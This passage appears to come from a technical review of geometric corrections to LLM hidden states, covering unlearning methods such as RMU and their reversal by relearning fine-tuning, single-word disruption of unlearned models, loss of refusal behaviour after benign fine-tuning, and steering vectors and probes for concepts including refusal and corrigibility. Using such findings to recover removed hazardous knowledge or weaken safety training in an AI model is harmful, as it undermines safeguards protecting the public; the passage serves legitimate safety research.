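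The subscripts $o$, $u$ and $r$ stand for the original, unlearned and retrained model. Unlearning mostly changed the few components with the highest variance. Fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change along these components, but much less of the change along low-variance ones. The pattern was the same for all the losses, for several sizes of forget set, and for fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added weights.

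Recovery is a noisy measure for the low-variance components because its denominator is small wherever unlearning changed little. The components also come from all token positions, so in a layer where the feed-forward block writes a massive activation, the top component could describe the first token instead of anything about the subject.

### The linearised theory

To explain these patterns, Xiao and colleagues assume that the weights change so little that hidden states respond linearly. They also assume that a gradient $g$ computed on one token moves every token's state by the same multiple of $-g$. For a squared-error loss with target $t$, the gradient is proportional to $h - t$. If the target is small and unrelated to the state, the gradient varies along component $k$ about as much as the states do. With $\sigma_k^2$ for the variance of the states along $v_k$, many small random steps then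 give

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left((h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k\right)^2\right] \propto \sigma_k^2$$

For later fine-tuning over $T$ steps, the theory predicts

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T}$$

where $c$ is a constant unrelated to the one in RMU's target. When fine-tuning has reversed 95% of the change along a high-variance component, it has reversed only 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

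If unlearning typically changes each component in proportion to $\sigma_k$, as in the formula, the change is the same number of standard deviations in every direction. Unlearning would then change the high-variance components most in absolute terms, but no more than the others relative to how much each normally varies.

RMU also fits the theory poorly, because the derivation treats the pull towards the target $cu$ as minor noise. This target is the same vector at every step and need not be small, so the pull accumulates instead of averaging out.

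The recovery formula also requires the fine-tuning loss to curve most steeply along the directions where the states vary most. Xiao and colleagues argue that this holds approximately in a well-trained model. But Azizi and colleagues found that high-curvature directions overlapped with high-variance directions no more than random ones would. They used a different model and different losses, so the results may be compatible, but the measured recovery is better established than this explanation of it.

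### Removing the high-variance directions from the loss

The correction, Minor Component Unlearning, projects out the mean direction and the top principal components before computing the loss:

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

In this formula, $v_0$ is the direction of the mean. The formula applies top-component removal to a training loss. In the main experiments, $K$ was 8 for biology and 32 for the other two datasets. Because the loss depends only on $P(h)$, its gradient with respect to the hidden state has no component along the removed directions.

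Xiao and colleagues tested the correction alone and together with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier method by Sondej and Yang that filters common components out of the weight gradients. The table gives the average probability (%) of the correct answer after relearning, without and with the correction. The questions covered held-out parts of the forgotten material. The original model scored 57.6 on cybersecurity, 64.0 on biology and 68.4 on dates of historical events.

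| Loss | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6 → 53.9 | 49.8 → 48.7 | 64.3 → 54.9 |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5 → 43.3 | 47.6 → 39.5 | 37.4 → 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 → 52.0 | 58.8 → 57.5 | 51.5 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 → 31.6 | 29.7 → 26.4 | 39.4 → 30.9 |

The correction lowered accuracy after relearning in all twelve comparisons, but without the gradient filter, the reduction was usually small and most of the forgotten knowledge returned.

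The arithmetic of a weight update suggests a reason. If a layer computes $z = Wa$, a gradient step on one text changes $W$ by $-\eta\,g\,a^\top$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The output for another text with input $a'$ then changes by

$$\Delta z' = -\eta\,(a \cdot a')\,g$$

The correction changes $g$ but not $a \cdot a'$. Suppose the inputs are as crowded as in the earlier example, with a shared part of squared length 9 and a text-specific part of squared length 1. Then $a \cdot a'$ is 10 for the text itself and 9 for an unrelated text, so the unrelated text moves 90% as far. CIR also removes the common components from $a$. If it removes the whole shared part, the product for an unrelated text falls to 0.

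This would also explain why the filter protected the model's other knowledge. In the cybersecurity experiment, RMU alone lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 65.1% to 52.8%, while RMU with CIR lowered it only to 64.1%. Before relearning, the two models did about equally badly on the forgotten material. Crowding in the inputs to a layer may therefore do more damage than crowding in the states that the loss measures, although Xiao and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

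The best evidence that the high-variance directions matter comes from a control that removes subspaces of equal size. In MLP Breaking with CIR on the cybersecurity data, removing the mean and the top 31 components lowered accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. Removing the next 32 components gave 36.9%, and removing 32 random directions gave 37.6%, so losing 32 dimensions has almost no effect by itself. The order of the results was the same for biology.

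The detailed results are less stable. For biology, keeping the mean and removing only principal components raised accuracy after relearning to 35.4%, from 29.7% without any correction. Removing the mean and one component gave 36.7%, while removing the mean and three gave 24.3%. The biology set has 144 questions, of which about 29 were held out, so a single question changes accuracy by more than three percentage points. These large differences between similar settings suggest that a single run is not very reliable.

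The amount of forgetting before relearning does not explain the gain. When accuracy before relearning was nearly equal, the correction still lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% for cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% for biology. However, the corrected models had trained longer to reach that starting accuracy (208 steps instead of 96 for cybersecurity). The correction also lowered accuracy after relearning in all six tests on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

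Sharpness-aware minimisation, which has no link to principal components, does about as well as the geometric correction. It trains the model towards weights whose loss changes little under small disturbances. Xiao and colleagues call its benefits limited, but in six of the twelve comparisons in their full results, accuracy after relearning is lower with this method than with the geometric correction. One of the six may contain a copying error, because every figure for the dates data is identical to the corresponding figure for cybersecurity. The experiment shows that unlearning losses follow the high-variance directions and that avoiding these directions can help, but it doesn't show that these directions are the main reason unlearning is fragile.

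### Single words that disrupt unlearned models

RMU can also make a model sensitive to individual words. Dang and colleagues took questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. In the original Zephyr-7B, this raised accuracy from 58.4% to 59.8%, probably because the new option was clearly out of place. After RMU, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 56.8% to 47.3%.

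The original model's result rules out that the replacement makes the questions harder. But RMU models could still be reacting to the word's meaning rather than its form, because the term belongs to the subject that RMU was supposed to remove. A model that had learned to fail whenever virology came up would behave the same way. Testing an equally rare neutral word, and a virology question without typical terms, would help distinguish between these explanations.

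In either case, the data is a more likely cause than the geometry. The forget set contains technical texts and the retain set consists of Wikipedia articles, so technical terms distinguish the two almost perfectly. RMU also applies its target at every token. The retain term limits how far the states of common words can move, because those words occur in both sets, but it does little to constrain the states of words that are rare in Wikipedia. A model can therefore reduce the loss by reacting to those rare words, whatever the surrounding sentence means.

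Two comparisons by Dang and colleagues support this. Models trained with six combinations of losses that act on the output, instead of pushing hidden states towards a target, did worse on average, with accuracies between 24.9% and 43.2% on the altered questions. Dang and colleagues also replaced RMU's target with the original state plus a random vector whose entries are centred on zero. Accuracy on the altered questions was 48.8%, close to RMU's 47.3%, so the uneven spread of RMU's targets probably isn't what makes the model sensitive. The comparison is imperfect because this variant also keeps the original state, which RMU does not.

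Dang and colleagues reduced the sensitivity by adding random noise to the states that the retain term tries to preserve. Accuracy on the altered questions rose to 52.3% for RMU and 56.4% for the variant with the centred target. The models with added noise also recovered forgotten knowledge faster in later fine-tuning.

### What the Safety-Direction Penalty restrains

Zhu and colleagues developed their penalty because fine-tuning on harmless data can make some models, but not others, give more harmful answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 harmless worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. On 300 harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger one. The problem did not appear in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, or when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on a different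 mathematics dataset. In Gemma, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.7% to 5.0%.

The penalty worked in both affected models, but the choice of layers mattered. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

| Model | Penalised layers | Harmful answers | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 20.3% | 57.9% |
| | 20 and 21 | 14.3% | 46.0% |
| | 20 to 26 | 18.7% | 62.8% |
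| | 19 to 32 | 10.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 25.3% | 76.5% |
| | 15 to 19 | 11.3% | 79.4% |
| | 15 to 23 | 19.3% | 79.1% |

Movement along the safety direction can shift to layers without a penalty. When Zhu and colleagues penalised layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model, movement there fell to almost zero but stayed at about its old level in later layers. A penalty on layers 20 and 21 alone made the average movement in the next five layers 2.8 times as large. This can happen because later layers can restore what the penalty removed earlier. In the 7B model, extending the penalty to layer 23 more than doubled the movement in layer 24, from −2.66 to −5.90.

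The safety direction, read at the last token, may encode the refusal template as well as the decision to refuse, because every refusal used to compute it is the same two sentences, while the compliant replies differ from prompt to prompt. Zhu and colleagues chose a single template to reduce noise, and they acknowledge that the resulting direction may not cover the variety of natural refusals. Their experiments vary the layers and the penalty weight but not the refusal wording, so the template's effect on the direction is an inference. Computing a second direction from differently worded refusals would test it. The two directions could be very different, since Braun and colleagues found low cosines between vectors from different prompt formats.

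The 7B model's behaviour gives some reason to suspect that format is involved. Fine-tuning taught it to write out its reasoning before answering. Without the penalty, it did this for 60% of the harmful prompts, and 39% of those responses were harmful. With the penalty, it did this for 18% of the prompts, and 42% of those responses were harmful. About 4% of the responses without written reasoning were harmful in both cases. The entire improvement therefore came from the model writing out its reasoning less often. One would expect this if the direction partly encodes the format of a reply, but it could also happen if the penalty restrained learning in general.

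The 3B model changed in the opposite way. With the penalty, it wrote out its reasoning for every prompt. Among responses with written-out reasoning, the share of harmful answers fell from 42% to 10%, a drop that suppressing the format cannot explain.

Zhu and colleagues also report a correlation between movement along the direction and the change in a prompt's harmfulness score (0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model). They take this as evidence that prompts whose states move further from refusal become less safe. But they count movement towards refusal as positive and give harmful answers high scores, so a positive correlation supports their reading only if they calculated the change as the old score minus the new one. They do not state which score they subtracted from which.

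Training computes the penalty only on the reasoning data, but the penalty has to limit movement on harmful prompts. Zhu and colleagues argue that its effect transfers because the same weight change applies to every input. The change in the hidden state still depends on the input, so transfer is not guaranteed. It did occur in the 7B model, where the average movement on harmful prompts in layers 15 to 19 shrank from −7.08 to +0.05. Crowding may have helped, because inputs with a large shared part respond similarly to the same weight change.

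### Whitening in the diagnosis but not in the penalty

Zhu and colleagues use whitening only when they compare the safety direction with one that separates correct from incorrect solutions. In the layers they first chose to penalise, the cosine between the two directions after whitening is negative and averages about 0.13 in magnitude, although it reaches 0.75 in late layers of the 7B model. They conclude that better reasoning moves the hidden states slightly away from refusal.

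Whitening does not make this comparison reliable, because the whitened cosine may mostly reflect directions in which the prompts used to compute the covariance matrix do not vary. The matrix comes from 600 prompts, but the smaller model's hidden states have 2,048 coordinates, so the sample has no variance in at least 1,449 directions. Zhu and colleagues add 0.001 to every variance to make the matrix invertible, which gives those directions a weight of 1,000, compared with about 1 for a direction with a variance of 1.

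The reasoning direction also has a confound that whitening cannot remove. The correct solutions are reference texts, but the model wrote the incorrect ones, so the difference between their means reflects both source and correctness.

The penalty uses raw projections, so layers with large movements dominate it. In the 3B model after ordinary fine-tuning, the average movement size was 0.47 in layers 20 to 26 and 2.53 in layers 27 to 32. The penalty squares these values, so a typical layer in the later group contributes about 29 times as much as one in the earlier group. Dividing each layer's movement by its usual spread would give the layers more equal weight.

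### Aligning the states of correct answers

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with and without their alignment loss. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 37.4% to 41.2% in the 1.7B model, from 52.0% to 58.2% in the 4B model and from 60.3% to 65.7% in the 14B model.

These experiments used no centring or other correction for anisotropy in the hidden states. The closest control is a loss that pulls together the hidden states of all solutions to a problem, right or wrong. If the gain came from making the states more alike in general, this loss should help as much. The table gives the 4B model's average accuracy on four benchmarks.

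| Added loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Pull correct solutions together | 49.7% |
| Pull all solutions together | 42.6% |
| Push all solutions apart | 45.3% |
| Push incorrect solutions apart | 44.4% |
| Push correct and incorrect solutions apart | 41.2% |

Pulling the hidden states of all solutions together, correct and incorrect, helped very little, so a general increase in cosine similarity does not explain the gain. The result also counts against the explanation that the loss only makes the output format more consistent. Wang and colleagues read the state just before the marker that introduces the final answer, where the last layer is about to predict the same marker in every solution. If the loss helped only by making that prediction more consistent, including incorrect solutions should not have mattered.

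However, pushing all solutions apart also improved accuracy on all four benchmarks, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that only their own loss gives a consistent improvement. Some of the gain may therefore come from variation between training runs or from adding any mild extra loss. Accuracy also depended heavily on the weight $\lambda$, falling to 43.8% when it was halved and to 40.4% when it was multiplied by five. Wang and colleagues compared settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, which could inflate the figure for the 4B model. The gains in the other two models are better evidence that the method works.

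The gain also depends on where one measures the angle. When Wang and colleagues aligned the logits instead of the last hidden states, average accuracy was 42.6%, barely above the baseline. The logits are a linear function of the final state, so if two states point the same way, their logits do too. Aligning the states therefore satisfies both losses, but the losses weight the coordinates differently during training. A centred or whitened version of the loss would change the weighting again, and its effect is hard to predict from these results.

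### Directions that rotate during training

The Safety-Direction Penalty uses a direction computed before training, so it depends on that direction keeping its meaning. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) examined how far a direction can turn by computing the difference of means between 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions, first in Qwen3-0.6B and then in a public version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

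The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 over the 28 layers, with a minimum of 0.17. The best new direction still separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUROC 1.00), as the old one had in the original model. At a cosine of 0.453, only about 21% of the new direction's squared length lies along the old one, so a penalty along the old direction would not restrain the rest of the movement along the new one.

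Constant offsets cancel, so they cannot explain the rotation. Vocabulary differences could, since a classifier that used only word frequencies in the text reached an AUROC of 0.991. The direction may therefore partly represent vocabulary, and its rotation need not reflect any change in how the model reasons. Nabi also did not train the second model, so any other differences between the two versions could affect the comparison.

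The old direction may still work despite the rotation. At the average cosine, it would still capture 45% of the distance between the new class means, which could be enough to tell the groups apart. Nabi tested each direction only on the model it came from. Scoring the new model's states with the old direction would show whether it still works as a probe. For a direction-based loss, researchers would also have to test whether restraining movement along the old direction still protects the behaviour.

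Nabi suggests recomputing the direction during training. This would track the rotation, but also any confound in the contrast data. For the Safety-Direction Penalty, each new direction would come from the same two-sentence refusal.

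## Trials of geometric corrections on steering vectors and probes

Geometric corrections are easier to test on steering vectors and probes than on training losses, where each test takes a new training run. A researcher can compute a steering vector or probe with and without the correction and try both versions on the same model. The corrections range from subtracting a single mean to rescaling every direction in the space. Stronger corrections can also remove more of the concept that the vector or probe is meant to capture.

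### Centring with only a target dataset

A difference of means needs two contrast sets, but some behaviours have no natural opposite. It is unclear, for example, what to contrast with a fantasy story. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, built steering vectors from a target dataset and a sample of general text:

1. Average the hidden states of the target dataset at one layer over all tokens to get $\mu_{\text{target}}$.
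2. Do the same with a sample of training data to get $\mu_{\text{training}}$.
3. While the model writes, add a multiple of $\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{training}}$ to the hidden state of the last token.

The idea comes from Mu and Viswanath's work on static word vectors, and the motivation is anisotropy. Jorgensen and colleagues model a hidden state as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + n_i$$

where $f$ is the target behaviour, $b$ is an offset common to all text, and $n_i$ is specific to one text. Averaging many texts cancels $n_i$ but keeps $b$, which makes the offset more dominant. If $b$ has a squared length of 9 and the behaviour a squared length of 0.1, the offset makes up 99% of the average's squared length.

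In GPT-2 XL, the uncentred steering vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all promoted the same five tokens, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centring, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports vector promoted "victorious" and "triumph".

The clearest gain in behaviour came from function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. In GPT-J-6B, centring a simple average of hidden states raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15. Most of this gain came from the capitals and English-to-French translation tasks, and centring did not help at every layer.

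In a second test, GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments. A centred vector from a set of "loving" texts reduced toxicity more than the uncentred vector. It also did better than ActAdd, an earlier method that subtracts the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love". But ActAdd used one pair of prompts instead of a dataset, so only the comparison with the uncentred vector isolates the effect of centring. In a third test, centred vectors changed the genre of stories, but the baseline was the unsteered model, so this result shows only that the vectors work.

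Centring helps here, as the algebra predicts, because the uncentred vector is the mean of a single class. The centred vector is a difference of means with general text as the negative set, but this comparison also introduces confounds. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote the "loving" texts, so the vector may contain GPT-3.5's style as well as affection.

Differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict how much centring helped, although Jorgensen and colleagues had expected it to help most where anisotropy is strongest. This may be because the harm depends on the size of the offset $b$ relative to the behavioural component $\alpha f$. A layer where both are equally large may need centring less than a layer where both are small but the offset is much larger than the behavioural component.

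### Projecting out the components of neutral text

Top-component removal can change a vector that centring would leave alone. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used it at Anthropic to build vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. Claude wrote 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics.
2. The researchers averaged the hidden states in each story from the 50th token onward, then averaged over all stories for an emotion. Subtracting the mean across emotions gave the raw vector $v_e$.
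3. They ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the top principal components $u_1, \dots, u_k$ that together explain 50% of the variance.
4. They projected these components out of each emotion vector:

$$\tilde v_e = v_e - \sum_{j=1}^{k}(u_j \cdot v_e)\,u_j$$

Sofroniew and colleagues added this step because confounds unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the readings from the raw vectors. They reasoned that directions along which neutral text varies should have little to do with emotion. The step reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but their qualitative findings also held with the raw vectors.

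The design of the data may explain why the raw vectors were already good. Every emotion has the same 100 topics, so a topic cannot easily become part of an emotion vector. Starting at the 50th token also leaves out the first token and its massive activation.

To check that the vectors respond to meaning, the researchers changed only the number in prompts, such as the dose in a prompt about taking a painkiller. The emotion readings changed with the danger that the number implied. Adding the "blissful" vector to descriptions of activities also raised Claude's preference for them by an average of 212 Elo points (a rating based on pairwise choices), and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. These tests support the vectors as a whole, but they do not measure what the projection contributed.

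### Raw and cleaned emotion vectors in other models

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on the base Gemma 2 27B model, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude and 500 neutral dialogues. The projection removed 18% of the variance in the raw vectors, so a typical vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with its cleaned version.

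This loss is larger than expected by chance. If each dialogue supplies one hidden state, at most 250 components are needed to explain half the variance. A random direction in Gemma's 4,608 dimensions would then lose at most about 5% of its squared length on average. The emotion vectors therefore overlap with the leading components of neutral text, but the overlap could be a confound or part of the emotion. The neutral texts were conversations with an assistant and the emotional ones were stories, so these components may also describe variation that matters little in stories.

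After cleaning, the geometry resembled Claude's. The first principal component of Gemma's emotion vectors explained 26.7% of their variance, compared with about 27% in Claude. Its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. Cleaning probably did not create this structure. For example, the correlation between a vector's length and its position on the pleasantness axis was 0.37 before cleaning and 0.41 after. Hollowell did not test steering.

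Cleaning did not remove every link to the surface of the text. On new documents, at least 52% of the cleaned vectors had their highest reading on a token that Hollowell classes as structurally non-conceptual. These peaks are not necessarily errors, because Tigges and colleagues found that models collect sentiment at commas and full stops. There is more direct evidence of surface influence in Gemma's input embeddings, which ignore context. They already contained much of the emotion geometry, and their correlation with human pleasantness ratings was 0.48. Neutral text contains too little emotional vocabulary to show whether that vocabulary is a confound.

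Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared raw and cleaned vectors on detection and steering as well as geometry. They used two small Qwen2.5 models and GoEmotions, a dataset of short online comments labelled by emotion. The table gives their results for vectors cleaned with 12,810 neutral comments and the same 50% threshold.

| Test | Result of cleaning |
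|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in new texts | Better |
| Cosine between the emotion-based valence direction and a sentiment direction | Higher |
| Classifying sentiment from the emotion scores | No consistent improvement |
| Steering sentiment with the valence direction | Stronger than the best of 50 random directions; the raw direction was weaker |

The valence direction is the mean of four pleasant emotions minus the mean of four unpleasant ones. Steering with it gave the most direct evidence that removing neutral components can improve a steering vector. However, Khan and colleagues chose the layer for all later tests by how well the cleaned vectors recognised emotions, so the raw vectors might have done better at another layer.

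Massive activations may explain why the raw direction was so weak. Khan and colleagues averaged over all ordinary tokens in short comments, and Qwen2.5 has no start token, so a massive activation could fall on the first word and be included in the average. The raw vector would then partly reflect differences in length between pleasant and unpleasant comments. Length would also be a leading source of variance in the neutral comments, so the projection would remove it. Repeating the comparison without the first token would test this explanation.

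Cleaning also preserved information that the models use for sentiment. Khan and colleagues deleted the space spanned by the emotion vectors and compared the effect with that of deleting random directions, adjusting the amount removed so that the hidden states changed equally. On tweets, deleting the raw space lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than the random control did in the smaller model and by 1.10 points more in the larger one. Deleting either the raw or the cleaned space had a significant effect on tweets in both models, but neither had a significant effect on film reviews.

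### From the discriminant to the mean difference

Top-component removal deletes a few directions, whereas covariance adjustment shrinks each direction according to how much the hidden states vary along it within a class, which amounts to whitening a probe. Sadeghi and Becker tested how much adjustment is best for probing and for steering. They varied $\lambda$, in units of the average within-class variance per coordinate $\tau$, in their regularised discriminant $w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$. The adjustment is strong at $\lambda = \tau$, while a very large $\lambda$ gives the plain mean difference.

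The main experiment covered truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. It tested 13 values of $\lambda$ and the mean difference at one layer slightly before the middle of each model. To measure truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker compared the log-probability of a true answer with that of the best false one. For sentiment, they compared the log-probabilities of positive and negative words after a review.

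A vector can look better simply because it pushes harder, so they compared directions at the same side effect on neutral text. With $p_0$ and $p_T$ for the next-token probabilities before and after steering, they averaged the Kullback–Leibler divergence over 200 sentences from Wikipedia:

$$K = \operatorname*{mean}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

They then compared the effects of all directions at the value of $K$ that the mean difference produced at a fixed strength.

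With strong adjustment, probing reached a best AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the mean difference. The last two columns of the table give steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. In each cell, the number before the arrow comes from the main experiment, and the number after it comes from a control that matched the texts for probing and steering.

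| Concept and model | Best $\lambda/\tau$ for probing | Best $\lambda/\tau$ for steering | Effect at $\lambda = \tau$ | Effect of best intermediate direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 → 0.29 | 1.01 → 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 → 0.19 | 1.10 → 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 → 1.30 | 1.07 → 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3 | 32 | 0.76 → 0.22 | 1.31 → 1.03 |
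| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 → 0.34 | 1.56 → 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 → 0.54 | 1.27 → 0.99 |

In the main experiment on truthfulness, a direction that was excellent for probing had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the mean difference. For sentiment, mild adjustment improved steering by 27–56%, and the gain held on reviews that Sadeghi and Becker had not used to choose $\lambda$.

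The gain for sentiment came largely from a mismatch in the data. The probe used the first 120 words of a review, but steering acted on a prompt made of 24 words of the review and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When the researchers computed the directions from the steering prompts instead, the gain vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The adjustment may have suppressed features of the longer reviews that were irrelevant to the steering prompt, and matching the texts would remove the same problem. The control also used much shorter texts for the probe, so matching may not explain all of the change.

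The large ratio for truthfulness in Gemma instead comes mainly from a weak baseline. Removing an instruction from the steering prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, which makes the intermediate direction look strong by comparison.

The separation between probing and steering is more stable than the size of any gain. In a sweep over ten layers, steering worked best with directions nearer the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early LLaMA layer where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. The 60 cases share three models and two datasets, so they are not independent. The main comparison was also made at a very small level of side effects, about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, though the best steering directions still had $\lambda$ of at least $3\tau$ when that level was quartered or quadrupled.

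### Why better reading can mean weaker steering

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the second component of the discriminant $(1, -0.9)$ only cancels noise, which does not help with steering. The discriminant therefore moves the first coordinate, which holds the concept, only 74% as far as a mean-difference vector of the same length does.

Sadeghi and Becker turned this into a prediction. If only movement along $\Delta\mu$ changes the behaviour, then at equal side effects

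$$\frac{\text{effect of } w_\lambda}{\text{effect of } \Delta\mu} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu)$$

where $a$ is the strength at which each direction reaches the permitted side effect. At $\lambda = \tau$, the cosine was 0.25–0.46. The side-effect limit allowed these directions 1.3–1.5 times the strength of the mean difference, too little to make up for the low cosine. Over the whole family, predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00.

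The prediction was too low in Gemma. There, the mean difference steered well but barely detected either concept, with AUROCs of 0.596 and 0.631. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of the vector that neither detects the concept nor steers. Such a component would hardly change the output on neutral text, so matching side effects allows a larger multiplier, which makes up for the length the component adds to the vector. For truthfulness at $\lambda = 100\tau$, the formula predicted 0.58 times the mean difference's effect, but the measured value was 1.03, as expected if the missing component were inert.

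This inert component may come from coordinates with extreme values. At the layer used in the experiment, hidden states had a length of about 40,000 in Gemma, compared with about 10 in LLaMA and 40 in Qwen. If extreme coordinates are the source, an artifact can ruin a steering vector as a probe but do little harm to steering once the steering strength is tuned for the model. The artifact would still matter when a researcher compares two vectors by cosine similarity or scales them to the same length.

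Transfers between models provide another test of the difference between the two roles. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models on neutral text. With $M_{A\to B}$ for the map from model A to model B, a steering vector and a probe transfer differently:

$$\Delta\mu_B = M_{A\to B}\,\Delta\mu_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$$

The steering rule maps a displacement into the target model, while the probe rule preserves the probe's score. Probes moved with the probe rule kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance performance, but the figure was between −10% and 17% for probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule. Gemma's steering vectors kept 62–81% of their effect in other models under the steering rule but almost none under the probe rule. These results match the algebra for rescaled hidden states, in which the mean difference and the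 discriminant also change differently.

The separation is weaker for a third concept. For questions that a model cannot answer, Sadeghi and Becker steered towards "unknown" and counted how often the model declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer it was uncertain about. The mean difference raised this rate by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18. A good probe can therefore also steer well, but this has to be checked for each concept.

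### Vectors that steer backwards

A mean-difference vector can detect a concept almost perfectly and still suppress it when added to a model's activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors in the outputs of individual attention heads. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: refusal, truthfulness, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

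For each model and concept, Torop and colleagues steered every head that separated the two classes well, usually with an AUROC above 0.85. They used more than 40 positive and negative strengths and discarded those that damaged the output. All 15 combinations of model and concept yielded inverted vectors. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, but the model favoured wealth-seeking answers less as the strength increased. Torop and colleagues selected the three strongest cases for each combination, so the experiment shows that inversion occurs but not how common it is.

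Inversion can arise when later layers subtract one head's output from another's. Suppose a concept raises the output of head A by 1 and that of head B by 0.5, and the strength of the behaviour is A minus B. Both heads detect the concept, and the behaviour strengthens by 0.5 when the concept is present. Adding the mean difference for both heads would have the same effect, but adding B's vector alone would weaken the behaviour. None of the standard geometric corrections would reveal this problem, because it comes from how later layers use the head.

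Torop and colleagues propose a remedy based on those later layers. They steer one head at several strengths and, before the model generates any text, measure whether the outputs of later heads move towards or away from the concept. If the average response is negative, they reverse the vector. This rule identified the correct sign for 81% of 90 selected vectors, half of which were inverted.

They then applied the rule to Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which steers the attention heads that best detect a concept. Choosing the sign for each head improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The other three were all in Qwen. In Gemma, the truthfulness score was 0.71 without steering. Ordinary ITI left the score unchanged when trying to raise it and increased it to 0.75 when trying to lower it. With the signs corrected, the scores were 0.82 and 0.65.

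### Rotation and the length of the hidden state

Besides correcting the steering vector itself, one can change how it is applied to a hidden state. Ordinary addition changes both the state's direction and length. Some newer methods instead rotate the state towards the steering vector and keep its length fixed, on the assumption that only the direction encodes the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this assumption in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

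The first question was whether hidden states lie near a sphere, which would make a fixed length natural. They do not in Gemma, where lengths vary widely in most layers. Lengths vary less in Llama and Qwen, where the standard deviation is typically 10–15% of the mean in the middle layers. But if 4,096 coordinates varied independently with equal variance, the standard deviation would be only about 1% of the mean. Lengths vary least after the final layer. The first token of a prompt has its own distribution of lengths because it acts as an attention sink.

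Almost all the information about the concepts was in the direction of the hidden states. For truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets, probes on states scaled to length one did about as well as probes on raw states. Probes given only the length were close to chance.

Length still affected the quality of the text. To separate it from direction, Aparin and Gaintseva replaced each state $x$ with

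$$y = \beta\,\|x\|\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v\right)$$

Here $s$ is the steering direction and $v$ is a unit vector along the part of $x$ perpendicular to it. The target cosine $\gamma$ sets the rotation, and $\beta$ sets the length. At $\gamma = 0.7$, making the state 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with strict rotation, which keeps the length fixed, while changes in $\beta$ shifted the scores for the intended concept by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Perplexity did not improve over the unsteered model.

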